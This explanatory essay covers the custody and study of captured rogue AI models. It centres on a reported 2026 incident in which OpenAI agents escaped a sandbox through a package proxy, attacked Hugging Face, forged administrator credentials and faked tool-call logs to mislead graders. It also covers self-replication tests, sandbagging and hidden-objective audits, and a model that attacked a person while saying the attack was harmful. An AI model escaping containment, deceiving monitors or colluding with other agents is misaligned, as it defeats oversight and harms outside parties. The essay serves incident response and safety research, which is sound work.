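# Running captured rogue AI systems for study: the risk of re-release and how to handle it

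## What is a captured rogue AI, and who might run one?

A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside the control of the people responsible for it and against their wishes. People who stop one usually have its files, most importantly its weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. A captured model is a copy of those weights held by people who have stopped the system. Investigators have good reasons to run a captured model, because much of its behaviour shows only when it runs, but running it could also let it escape control again. A re-release happens when a captured model, or a working copy of it, again acts outside anyone's control.

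No AI is known to have kept itself running on the open internet, so nobody has captured one yet. The closest case was in July 2026, when an internal OpenAI research model (IM1) drove an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then locked IM1's weights away.

### Weights, and what it takes to run them

A language model is a very large formula that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The weights are the numbers in the formula. Training adjusts them over weeks or months, and engineers save copies, called checkpoints, at intervals. One model can therefore exist as many closely related files.

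A model with 27 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 54 gigabytes. Rounding each weight to four bits reduces that to about 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. The largest models take up hundreds of gigabytes and need a server full of data-centre chips.

To use the file, someone has to load it into the memory of a suitable machine and start inference software, which does the multiplications and returns text a fragment at a time. The model only produces text. To act, it needs more software, often called a harness, which connects it to tools such as a command line. A model that can use such tools to act over many steps is called an agent. Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* describes the usual arrangement as a prompt loop. The harness sends the model a prompt asking for the next step, carries out the step, adds the result to the prompt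 and sends it again. For longer jobs, it opens secondary loops, each of which starts with a clean prompt, handles one step and returns the result.

A weights file on a disk has none of this, so it cannot run commands or start itself, but another program can start it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, imagines a rogue system that splits its weights across a network of consumer devices and leaves behind a program to monitor the news. When reports suggest that the emergency measures are ending, the program reassembles the weights and prompts the model with instructions written in advance. The scenario is hypothetical and would be slow and clumsy in practice, but it shows why it matters to investigators whether they copy only the weights, which are inert, or a whole disk, which may also contain a start-up script. Switching on a copy of the whole disk could start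 the agent before anyone has decided to run it.

### Four things that people call "escape"

News reports use "escaped" and "went rogue" for events that have little in common. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape and infiltrating an organisation from inside, and counts only the first two as having happened. For captured models, it helps to split full escape into two abilities, since a model must copy its weights to another machine and then survive there without help. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divide it further in RepliBench, a set of self-replication tests with separate tasks for obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights, replicating onto new computers and persisting on them for long periods.

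In the Hugging Face attack, AI agents broke out of a sandbox (a computing environment meant to keep what runs inside it from affecting anything outside) and broke into another company's servers (gained access without authorisation). OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability in a sandbox with no direct internet connection (OpenAI, 2026). The sandbox could reach one outside-facing service, a proxy that fetched software packages, which had a previously unknown flaw. Agents began using this flaw to reach the public internet on July 8, according to OpenAI's later technical report, and ran commands on Hugging Face's production servers between July 11 and 13. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, roughly 1,200 agents were on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the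 attack.

Most of that summer's other incidents were different. In many of them, according to Mint's *A user’s guide to the universe of rogue AI bots*, the testers had given the models internet access, and the models hacked or deceived people outside the test without having to break out of a sandbox. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three of the summer's incidents, involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, on the same level of its loss-of-control scale. That is reasonable as a measure of seriousness, but the shared level doesn't distinguish a sandbox that failed from one that was never closed. Anyone planning to run a captured model needs to know which of the two they are guarding against.

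Neither kind of incident required a model to move. According to OpenAI, the agents worked from inside its evaluation runs and sent commands to Hugging Face's machines, where a small script carried them out. Police who seized one of those machines that week would have found scripts and stolen credentials but no model.

The third kind is copying, which so far has happened only in tests. In May 2026 the research group Palisade Research told agents to break into other computers and replicate themselves. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reported that the best success rate had risen from 6 to 81 percent in a year. In one run an agent built on Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published), moved from the United States to Canada, Finland and India at about 50 minutes a hop and left a working copy in each country. The 81 percent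 rate was for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which has no access to its own weights and so installed Qwen's. The figure measures skill at breaking in and setting up a model, which is most of the work of self-copying, but no closed model has copied itself this way.

Outside experts were not very alarmed. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared the test machines to soft jelly because they were easy to break into. He also said that sending 100 gigabytes through a company network at every hop would be easy to notice. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* includes a similar objection about the hardware the largest models would need. The objections about data transfer and hardware are good ones for large models but weaker for small ones.

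The fourth kind, survival, now looks closest with small models. In October 2026 Anthropic published experiments on models that might spread through cheap household devices. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the separate steps but could not reliably complete the whole sequence, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). The open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it on a simplified network with some of the security removed. Anthropic projected that small models could do the same by the end of the year.

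By December 2026, AI systems had broken into computer systems and escaped containment in real incidents, and had copied weights between machines in tests. As far as anyone knows, none had survived on its own, but the only evidence for this is that nobody has seen one do so. The essay *…but have the weights left the server?* criticizes the response to the Hugging Face attack because nobody demanded evidence that the model had not left a copy running elsewhere. It considers such a copy unlikely but still calls for proof. That seems right, because a clean-up can't be called finished until someone has checked for copies.

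### How a copy could be captured

The simplest capture takes place inside the lab that made the model. The developer stops every job that uses it, gathers the checkpoints and restricts access, as OpenAI did with IM1. The developer knows what the checkpoints are, how they were produced and, in principle, where the copies are.

A rogue model that had left its lab would need somewhere to run, such as a rented server. The hosting company could freeze the machine, or police could seize it. Palisade's run spanned four countries, so a similar case could involve four legal systems. A seized disk may also not contain usable weights. During the Hugging Face attack, agents encrypted a stolen archive and split it into five parts before uploading it to a public page. A model that did the same with its own weights would leave investigators with fragments or a file they could not read.

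The machine might instead belong to a victim. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, at the University of Toronto and elsewhere, built a test worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that runs open-weight models on the computers it compromises. Anyone cleaning up after such a worm could find a complete model on an ordinary company server. A household device would yield less, since running a model in Anthropic's experiments involved pooling the computing power of many cheap devices. Some replicators would carry no weights. An agent can spread by copying only its harness and instructions while calling a model hosted elsewhere, in which case the model can be captured only at the host.

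Last, someone may find a file that an insider leaked or an agent uploaded to a file-sharing network or public model library. This is the worst starting point for custody, which means controlling every copy of a captured model and recording who holds it and who has used it. The finder cannot tell who else has downloaded the file and may not know what it is. A developer willing to compare the file with its own checkpoints could identify it.

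### Who would want to run it

The developer has the most to learn from a captured rogue AI and the best equipment for studying it. It needs to find out whether the fault came from the training data, the rewards or the test set-up, and whether related models share it. A fault in one model can raise doubts about many others. OpenAI, for example, halted training and use of both IM1 and the models derived from it.

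A government institute wants to assess for itself how dangerous the system is, because the developer has a stake in the result. These institutes already run the strongest models, and not always safely. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the models' activity reached real people and included attempts to trick them into adding malware to an open-source project.

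Police have different reasons for studying a captured system. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were behind the attack. A forensic unit wants to establish what the system did, to whom, who is responsible and where the other copies are. It also has to keep the original unaltered and let the defence try to reproduce its findings, so it may hold a copy for years, until the last appeal is over.

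Security firms would look for the model's techniques and the traces it leaves, so that their customers can recognise it. OpenAI brought in one such firm, CrowdStrike, to check its findings. The obvious experiment for a security firm is to run the model against realistic targets and watch what it does, which requires more connections and fewer restraints than any other use described here.

Academics and independent evaluators mostly want to find causes that hold beyond a single case. The METR and Redwood investigators learned a lot without taking custody of any system. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and a dump of the agents' messages. A university group without that kind of access would have to ask for the weights or find a copy.

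A hobbyist might also download a leaked model file and run it to see what it does. A model with 27 billion weights can run on a home computer. For a larger one, the hobbyist can rent graphics processors by the hour, but this puts the captured model on someone else's internet-connected server, which is roughly where a rogue system would try to go.

### The last copies

Suppose the clean-up works. Every running instance is off, the victims have wiped their machines, and the hosting companies have deleted what they found. The only copies left are those kept on purpose in labs, evidence stores and security firms' archives. These may be among the last places from which the system could return, much as a laboratory freezer can hold the last samples of a disease that has stopped spreading. The people who hold these copies also have a reason to switch the system on.

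How much the custody of a captured copy matters depends on whether the system is available elsewhere. If it ran on published weights such as Qwen's, locking up the captured weights protects nobody, since anyone can download the same ones. The parts that are hard to get elsewhere are the harness, the notes the system had built up and any further training. It may also never be possible to remove every copy in circulation. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic as advising people to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay". With an unreleased model like IM1, if no copy escaped, preventing its release depends entirely on the custody of the remaining copies.

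The published emergency plans for loss of control contain little guidance on captured systems. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), recommends agreed detection criteria, rehearsed escalation, and fast, flexible containment measures. None of the recommendations listed in its summary concerns copies kept after an incident. The closest is a call for governments to help protect model weights, which is about theft. At Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) grade loss of control by severity and by how hard it is to interrupt, then base their playbook on what a system is used for, what it can reach and what it is permitted to do. They wrote with ordinary deployments in mind, but running a captured model for study is also a deployment, so their rule of granting the fewest permissions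 the task needs applies unchanged.

Gruetzemacher comes closest, by splitting the response into containment, which stops the system operating freely, and threat neutralisation, which removes it before anyone lifts the emergency measures. Gruetzemacher warns that a system may survive containment, and that lifting the measures without neutralising it would return the situation to where it stood before. But the surviving copies Gruetzemacher describes are ones the AI has hidden, or ones that come back by default when the networks are restored. The discussion of neutralisation leaves open whether a system counts as neutralised while a working copy is kept in an evidence room.

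## What happened after OpenAI locked up the model behind the Hugging Face attack?

Since July 2026, OpenAI has kept IM1's weights but stopped running the model. IM1 is about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. OpenAI trained it to persist at long tasks and collaborate with other agents, and a few staff used it for research. IM1 should have been easy to capture, because OpenAI held it on its own machines and nobody has reported a copy anywhere else. But another checkpoint was found still running ten days after the alert that started the investigation.

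### Restarting before the cause was clear

The trouble began during training in May, when agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart started leaving one another notes in Artifactory, the service that fetched software packages for the sandboxes. By May 26, some had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access at about that time. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the next incident, in early July, did not know about the notes.

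OpenAI missed another chance in June. On June 26, agents took administrator control of Artifactory during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the wider network. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

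The agents' traffic brought Artifactory down on July 4. Responders found an administrator account that no human had created, along with plugins that let agents run commands on the service. They took Artifactory offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version running early on July 6, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. The earliest transcripts that METR later examined start around 21:00 UTC that evening. An agent reached a public website at 00:06 on July 8.

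The repair had closed the hole that the responders knew about, but agents then found another flaw in the same service. That service was the only one allowed to cross the network limit around the sandbox, so the limit failed again in the same place.

Rebuilding Artifactory also wiped the message board, but IM1 had trained while the board and the unintended internet access existed. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings during one of the runs that contributed to IM1, and had sometimes earned reward for it. So part of the cause was probably in the weights, which the repair didn't change. The responders had done what a security team normally does after a break-in. That makes sense when the intruder is somewhere else, but here the next scheduled step was to run the intruding model again.

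In the attack on Hugging Face that followed, agents used credentials that the company's users had exposed online, along with new flaws in its systems, to run commands on 41 of the production workers that serve its datasets. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at about 01:30 UTC on July 12, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible.

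### Secrets left behind for another model

Agents kept working against OpenAI's own network until July 19, when agents built on a different model got in using what earlier agents had left behind.

On July 13, agents had stolen the key that Artifactory uses to sign administrator credentials, which lets anyone who has it issue themselves valid credentials. Agents involved in the incident left signing-key material in the service's cache, along with the means to decrypt it and some code for forging credentials, in places that anyone on the system could read without logging in. The July 19 agents found all this and made themselves administrators again. They then took control of a computing cluster and set up connections that may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet. The access control inside OpenAI's network failed because the agents could present credentials that looked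 genuine.

OpenAI says this other model belongs to the same family as Astra, its next planned release, but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. IM1 was not yet locked up on July 19, so this was not a case of a captured model returning. But the second model needed only the files, so the same thing could still have happened if OpenAI had deleted every copy of IM1 on July 14 and left the cache and the signing key alone.

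Techniques also outlasted the agents that invented them. On July 13, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically because they were worried about impersonation. METR saw that a later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the practice, but it could not look further because of the dates agreed for its review.

Other leftovers could have run without any agent finding them. On July 9 an agent planted an altered software image in the cache under the name of a trusted one. If OpenAI's systems had created or restarted the right kind of test machine, that machine could have fetched the altered image and run it automatically. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. A start-up script on a seized disk poses the same danger.

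In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI rebuilt the compromised cluster and later removed Artifactory from this research environment. It had no direct control over some of the material, because agents had also stored files and credentials on public Hugging Face pages, text-sharing sites and a user's account at a third company.

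Investigators also need to keep some of this material as evidence. METR identified 5,855 files on the message board and decoded 4,489 of them, but ran or inspected far fewer. Many of the files came from agents building tools for cheating and breaking in. An archive like this needs its own custody arrangements, because another agent that obtained it could use it as the July 19 agents used the cache.

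### Locking up the weights

An alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19 started the investigation, and OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after a break-in to its systems. This was strong evidence that both companies were investigating the same incident.

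Shutting down the model itself took longer. OpenAI says that by July 23 staff had reported every workload using the IM1 family as shut down, and the company had locked down the weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and inference related to IM1 and the models derived from it. On July 29 it shut down another checkpoint from the family, which it describes only as "low-traffic".

A day earlier, on July 28, OpenAI had said publicly that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. This may have been true of the version that attacked Hugging Face, but readers would have taken it to mean that everything was off, when a closely related model was running.

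The checkpoint may have escaped notice because it was "low-traffic". A team that searches for a model by its use will find the busiest copies first. A copy that nobody is running has no traffic at all, so someone has to find it by searching storage. Training leaves many such files behind, and researchers may create another each time they move a model to a new cluster or start an experiment from an old checkpoint. OpenAI had its own training records and few users to ask. A police force with a seized server would have much less to go on, so it should expect its first count of the copies to be wrong.

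Descendants make the count harder because they need not share any weights with the original. One model can influence another by generating text for it to train on, and a search for copies of the weights file would not find that influence. The terms of METR's inquiry did not cover whether IM1 could have influenced OpenAI's products in this way.

OpenAI then moved the checkpoints it had found into restricted storage and removed the "available copies" from their original research locations. It also began rekeying the checkpoints, which normally means encrypting files under new keys so that the old keys no longer open them. These are sensible steps, but some copies may not have been available to remove, and the rekeying was still unfinished when OpenAI gave its account on August 26. In that account, OpenAI did not say how many checkpoints there were or who could decrypt them. It also did not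 mention any theft of weights or any search for copies outside its own systems.

Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly confirmed any of this. METR and Redwood had agreed not to assess OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. CrowdStrike validated what OpenAI calls key findings, but there is no indication that these included the custody of the weights. The public therefore has only OpenAI's word for where IM1 is and how many copies exist.

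### Conditions for switching models back on

OpenAI has not ruled out running the affected models again. It decides separately whether to re-enable each workload, and each is subject to guardrails on the environment, network access, prompts, monitoring and review. OpenAI did not automatically clear even its lower-risk cyber evaluations to restart.

OpenAI has some evidence for the condition about prompts. After the incident, it built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. With the harness and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses, this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold. A captured model's behaviour therefore depends heavily on the software around it, and investigators who load the weights into a bare harness may get a much more dangerous system than customers would encounter. The reduction is less reassuring when many agents are running.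 OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and the main message board began with just one of them.

The monitoring condition now has a time limit. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For the most serious alerts, it expects the teams it pages to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company believes that its current system for reading agents' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But it tested this retrospectively, after improving its monitors with this incident in mind, so the result gives little indication of how well they would catch a new kind of misbehaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring requires extra computing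 estimated at 20 percent of the inference being monitored.

Review was the weak point in early July, when nobody with authority over the restart understood what had gone wrong. OpenAI says it is now setting clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but it has not said whose approval IM1 would need. The published conditions also don't explicitly require that someone explain the original failure before a model runs again. The "review" condition may cover this, but the requirement should be written down because that explanation was missing on July 7.

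OpenAI applied similar caution to models not involved in the attack. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which it published on August 18, cited the incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the company's own "critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. After the incident, it had also stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever a job could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI then assessed each job before letting it resume, and that a significant number were still waiting in August. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to secured environments first.

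### What outsiders could learn from the records

On July 29, the day it found the stray checkpoint, OpenAI agreed terms with METR and Redwood for an outside inquiry. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood visited three times between then and August 16, for a total of six days. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact anything not already public. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions, but it acknowledged that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

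The investigators began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they reported that this set was incomplete, OpenAI ran a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board and supplied an overlapping set of 1,196, bringing the total to about 1,300. Each transcript contained one agent's actions and its raw written reasoning. The more than 70,000 messages and files came from a copy of the package cache, which had some 20 million entries. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers and used roughly $400,000 in free API credits to have AI agents read the material.

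They could not ask IM1 any questions. METR calls this model HPIM, for "highly persistent internal model". OpenAI says its own researchers had no access either, a decision some people dispute.

The records still showed that IM1 accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other 5 percent. To check how complete their evidence was, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant traffic.

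They also corrected OpenAI's initial explanation, given on July 21, that its models broke into Hugging Face to get test solutions. Many agents on the message board already had a way to work out the secret string that counts as an answer in ExploitGym. Their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated grader to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had got by cheating. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the strings they had, and the attack did nothing for their scores.

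Much of the pressure came from the test. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents' reasoning also shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway, which would have been hard to infer from server logs.

The inquiry's terms did not cover other questions, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances. OpenAI has looked into the training history. The second question is harder to answer from any number of transcripts, because they record only what the agents did in the circumstances that occurred.

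The transcripts themselves may also not be fully reliable. At least 96 of them, about 7 percent, contain tool calls (records of a command and its result) that agents had faked. The agents had tampered with the software that carried out their commands, so a transcript could show one command while a different one ran. In one trial, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The fakes METR found were all small, obvious experiments like this, and the transcripts still showed the agents setting them up. But METR's automated search missed some fakes, including some by the agent that had founded the main message board.

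OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, but METR found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI had supplied. The two organisations may have had different logs in mind, and METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before both reports came out on August 26. Until one of them explains the difference, it is safer to assume that a log is only as trustworthy as the machine that feeds it. The message board may also be less reliable, because OpenAI copied it on July 20, after agents had gained access that could have let them delete or edit messages. METR thinks it unlikely that they materially altered it but could not rule that out.

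Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. One overlooked a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious or deceptive.

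Sol had also taken part in the attack, as the model behind a minority of the agents. METR could not rule out that Sol lied in its analysis, or that reading so much about agents colluding made it more inclined to collude. The investigators noticed no lies, but they were not confident that they would have noticed any.

The order of events is probably the investigators' firmest finding. They could trace messages to the agents that wrote them, and they tested their method for reconstructing times against 20 exact timestamps from OpenAI. Their account of the agents' goals depends more on Sol, although METR quotes enough raw reasoning to make the explanation about the grader convincing. Using a model from another developer would at least have avoided the concern about having a participant as the analyst. Hugging Face had used open-source models to reconstruct the attack, and OpenAI could presumably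 have run one on its premises without sharing the transcripts outside the company.

### IM1 since August

OpenAI has changed its view of the incident since it locked up the model. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page OpenAI was still updating in September, explains that the company first saw the incident mainly as a security problem. OpenAI now attributes the intrusion to models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. The newer explanation better justifies locking up the weights, because patching Artifactory would not remove a tendency the model acquired in training.

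The Hugging Face attack also gave OpenAI a reason to look for earlier incidents. By September 25 it had notified dozens of outside organisations about its models' activity during training and evaluations, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. Some agents had posted messages for one another on public wiki pages, leaving at least some material on websites whose owners had never heard of the tests. OpenAI still ranks the Hugging Face attack as the most severe case it has found. Later news has mostly been about other models. One of them escaped a sandbox on September 20, and OpenAI then paused it, according to thezvi's *What Also Happened*.

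There is no known public report of anyone running IM1 again, studying its weights or deleting them. A small doubt remains about whether anyone ran it again, because OpenAI did not name the model it used to measure the hundredfold effect of ChatGPT's harness and instructions. If that model was IM1, somebody ran it after the attack, either in the few days before the lock-up was complete or under an exception that OpenAI has not described.

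## What can investigators learn without running the model, and what takes a run?

METR and Redwood reconstructed the Hugging Face attack from records alone, but investigators would have to run IM1 to find out what it would have done with an easier task or a clearer warning. They would also have to run it to examine its internal activity, which the model file doesn't contain. But runs differ greatly in how much the model can do, and investigators can learn a lot before they give it a command line or a network.

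The table sets out the main methods, starting with those that expose the outside world least.

| Method | What it can answer | What it leaves open | What the model gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the logs | What the system did, in what order, and the reasons it wrote down | What it would have done in other circumstances | Nothing |
| Examine the file | What kind of model it is, where it came from, whether the file hides code | How it behaves | Nothing, unless hidden code starts it |
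| Feed it chosen text, with no tools, and record its internal activity | What it recognises, and whether it has some kinds of planted trigger or objective | What it would do over many steps | A working copy, with no means of acting |
| Hold a conversation | What it knows, and how it judges a situation when asked | Whether it acts on those judgements | A person who reads what it writes |
| Let it act in a simulated world | What it attempts, and which changes make it stop | Whether it would do the same if it thought the world was real | Many steps in which to plan, with feedback on each |
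| Let it act with a live connection | Whether its methods work on real systems and people | What it does only rarely | Real targets |

Investigators run the model whenever they give it text, even if it has no tools and nobody reads its answer. Reading logs and examining the model's file are static analysis, which means studying a program or model without running it. Everything lower in the table is dynamic analysis, which means running it and watching what it does.

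### Examining the file

A weights file contains named blocks of numbers. Investigators can use the sizes of the blocks to work out how many weights the model has and roughly how it is built, and therefore what hardware could have run it. They can check whether the file is an exact copy of a known model by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents. But changing a single weight or rounding the weights to save space changes the hash, so investigators have to compare the numbers themselves to identify an altered copy.

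If the file is an open-weight model with further training, investigators can subtract the published weights to see where that training changed the model and by how much. This doesn't show what the changes do, and nobody can yet determine a model's goals by inspecting its weights.

Even opening a model file carries a risk, because many use a Python format called pickle, which can contain instructions that run when the file is loaded. Nice (2026), in *Detecting AI Pickling*, built a collection of clean and poisoned model files and tested four scanners that look for such instructions without loading the file. The scanners could detect the hidden code, but some also flagged harmless files, and others missed poisoned files in particular formats. Nice concludes that a pass or fail from a single scanner is unreliable. Newer formats such as safetensors avoid the problem by storing only the model's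 numbers and a description of them. It is safer for an investigator to convert a pickle file to one of these formats, on a disposable machine with no network, before anyone tries to use the model.

### Recovering a model from memory

A rogue system may have encrypted the copy of its weights on disk, or loaded them from a server in another country. But while the system is running, the machine normally holds a usable copy in memory. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool called AiP, built to recover that copy.

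AiP starts from snapshots of a computer's main memory and its graphics chip's memory. Main memory contains an outline of the model, including its layers and their shapes. The graphics chip's memory often holds the model's weights, packed together with no markers between layers. AiP uses the outline to find the boundaries, rebuilds the model and starts it on the investigator's own machine. It recovered all 30 models in the tests, and the copies matched the originals.

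Oygenblik and colleagues also tested whether having the recovered model helps. They imagined a self-driving car that keeps training on the road and crashes after misreading a sign, because someone added doctored images to its training data. Without the weights, an investigator can only show the model test images and note its answers. With them, the investigator can use Neural Cleanse, which searches for the smallest alteration to an image that forces a given answer. An unusually small one suggests a planted trigger. In the simulated cases, testing without the weights took between 41 and 58 hours per model and missed every trigger. Neural Cleanse found all of them in about an hour and a half, but raised four false alarms.

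Neural Cleanse runs the recovered model repeatedly. Access to the weights makes those runs far more informative, but investigators still need to run the model.

The 30 models in the study all classified images or film reviews, and the largest had about 94 million weights. A language model with 27 billion weights is nearly 300 times larger, and the biggest language models run across many chips. AiP also assumes that the model runs on common, undisguised software. It does not cover cases where someone rewrites the graphics chip's driver software, which a rogue AI with good programming skills might attempt.

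Responders who cut the power to stop a rogue agent would lose the copy in memory. Taking a snapshot first would preserve that copy but might leave the agent running longer. Because AiP finishes by starting the model, investigators should also decide on recovery and restart separately, and put the recovered weights into custody between the two steps.

### Recording what happens inside

A model calculates a large set of intermediate numbers, called activations, between reading a text and producing an answer. The stored model file doesn't contain them, so investigators have to load the model, give it something to read and record them. This is the least exposed way to run a captured model, because the software can discard the answer or stop before the model produces one. The main new danger is that a working copy now exists, and someone could connect it to tools.

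The simplest tool is a linear probe. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* uses cats as an example. Researchers get the model to think about cats in many contexts, average the activations, and look for the same pattern elsewhere. A probe for deception would need examples in which the investigators already know that the model is deceiving someone, and they may have few of those for a newly captured model. More elaborate maps of a model's concepts have had a mixed record. In 2024 and 2025, they generally did no better than simpler methods on practical tasks such as lie detection.

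Auditing games test these instruments by giving investigators a model with a hidden objective. Anthropic researchers ran the best-known one. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit the quirks of reward models, the automated graders that score answers during training, and not to admit to this objective. If a grader was believed to favour recipes containing chocolate, for example, the model would add chocolate even where it didn't belong. Four teams then looked for worrying behaviour or goals in the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, tried to trick the model into revealing its objective and examined its activations. The fourth team could only send the model text and read its answers, and it did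 not find the objective.

That is good evidence for giving investigators more than chat access. But the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so we can't tell from the game which mattered more. Police who seized a server would probably have the weights but not the data, and no team worked under those conditions. A developer would have both, which is one reason its help is so valuable.

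In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published less encouraging results from a game about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms to hide an ability. One group of researchers trained some models to sandbag. Another group had ten detection methods to try but could not reliably tell those models from the rest. Training a suspected model on a correct demonstration of the task restored hidden abilities, but it also improved some of the models that weren't sandbagging. With a captured model, this method could also leave investigators with a more capable system than the one they captured. They should at least try it on a separate copy and delete that copy afterwards.

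Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, made progress in 2026. In October, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued that individual neurons (a network's basic calculating units) are much easier to understand than most researchers had thought. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main job. Mowshowitz reports in *I Can See Everything* that some people at OpenAI greeted this as a historic moment, while interpretability researchers were much calmer. Mowshowitz considers the work important but doesn't think it means interpretability will soon be solved. Knowing each neuron's main job also isn't enough to predict what a model will do, because behaviour comes from huge numbers of neurons acting together.

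These tools can't yet show that a captured model is safe, so a clean result is a poor reason to relax the controls. A suspicious result is still a good reason to investigate further.

### Asking the model

METR wants investigators to be able to run models implicated in incidents, and AISI has already done this with Anthropic's Mythos 5. During AISI's July 2026 tests, the model had created fake accounts to pressure the open-source project's maintainer, who had no connection to the test, into accepting its malware. In its reasoning, it described the people it was attacking as simulated.

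In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model from just before the attack. On long tasks, a harness periodically replaces the agent's history with a summary, because the full history is too long for the model to read. The AISI researchers edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, then either let the model continue its task or asked it questions about the maintainer. By changing facts in the summary, they could see which ones affected the model's behaviour, something investigators can't learn from logs.

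The researchers made up to 16 edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the model was on the real internet. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. It attacked anyway when it resumed the task, and did so in every sample even with all 16 edits. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts.

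An investigator who had only talked to Mythos 5 would have been reassured, but the model frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that this would harm real people. Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, did the same. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the models were simply asked whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what they said and what they did was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

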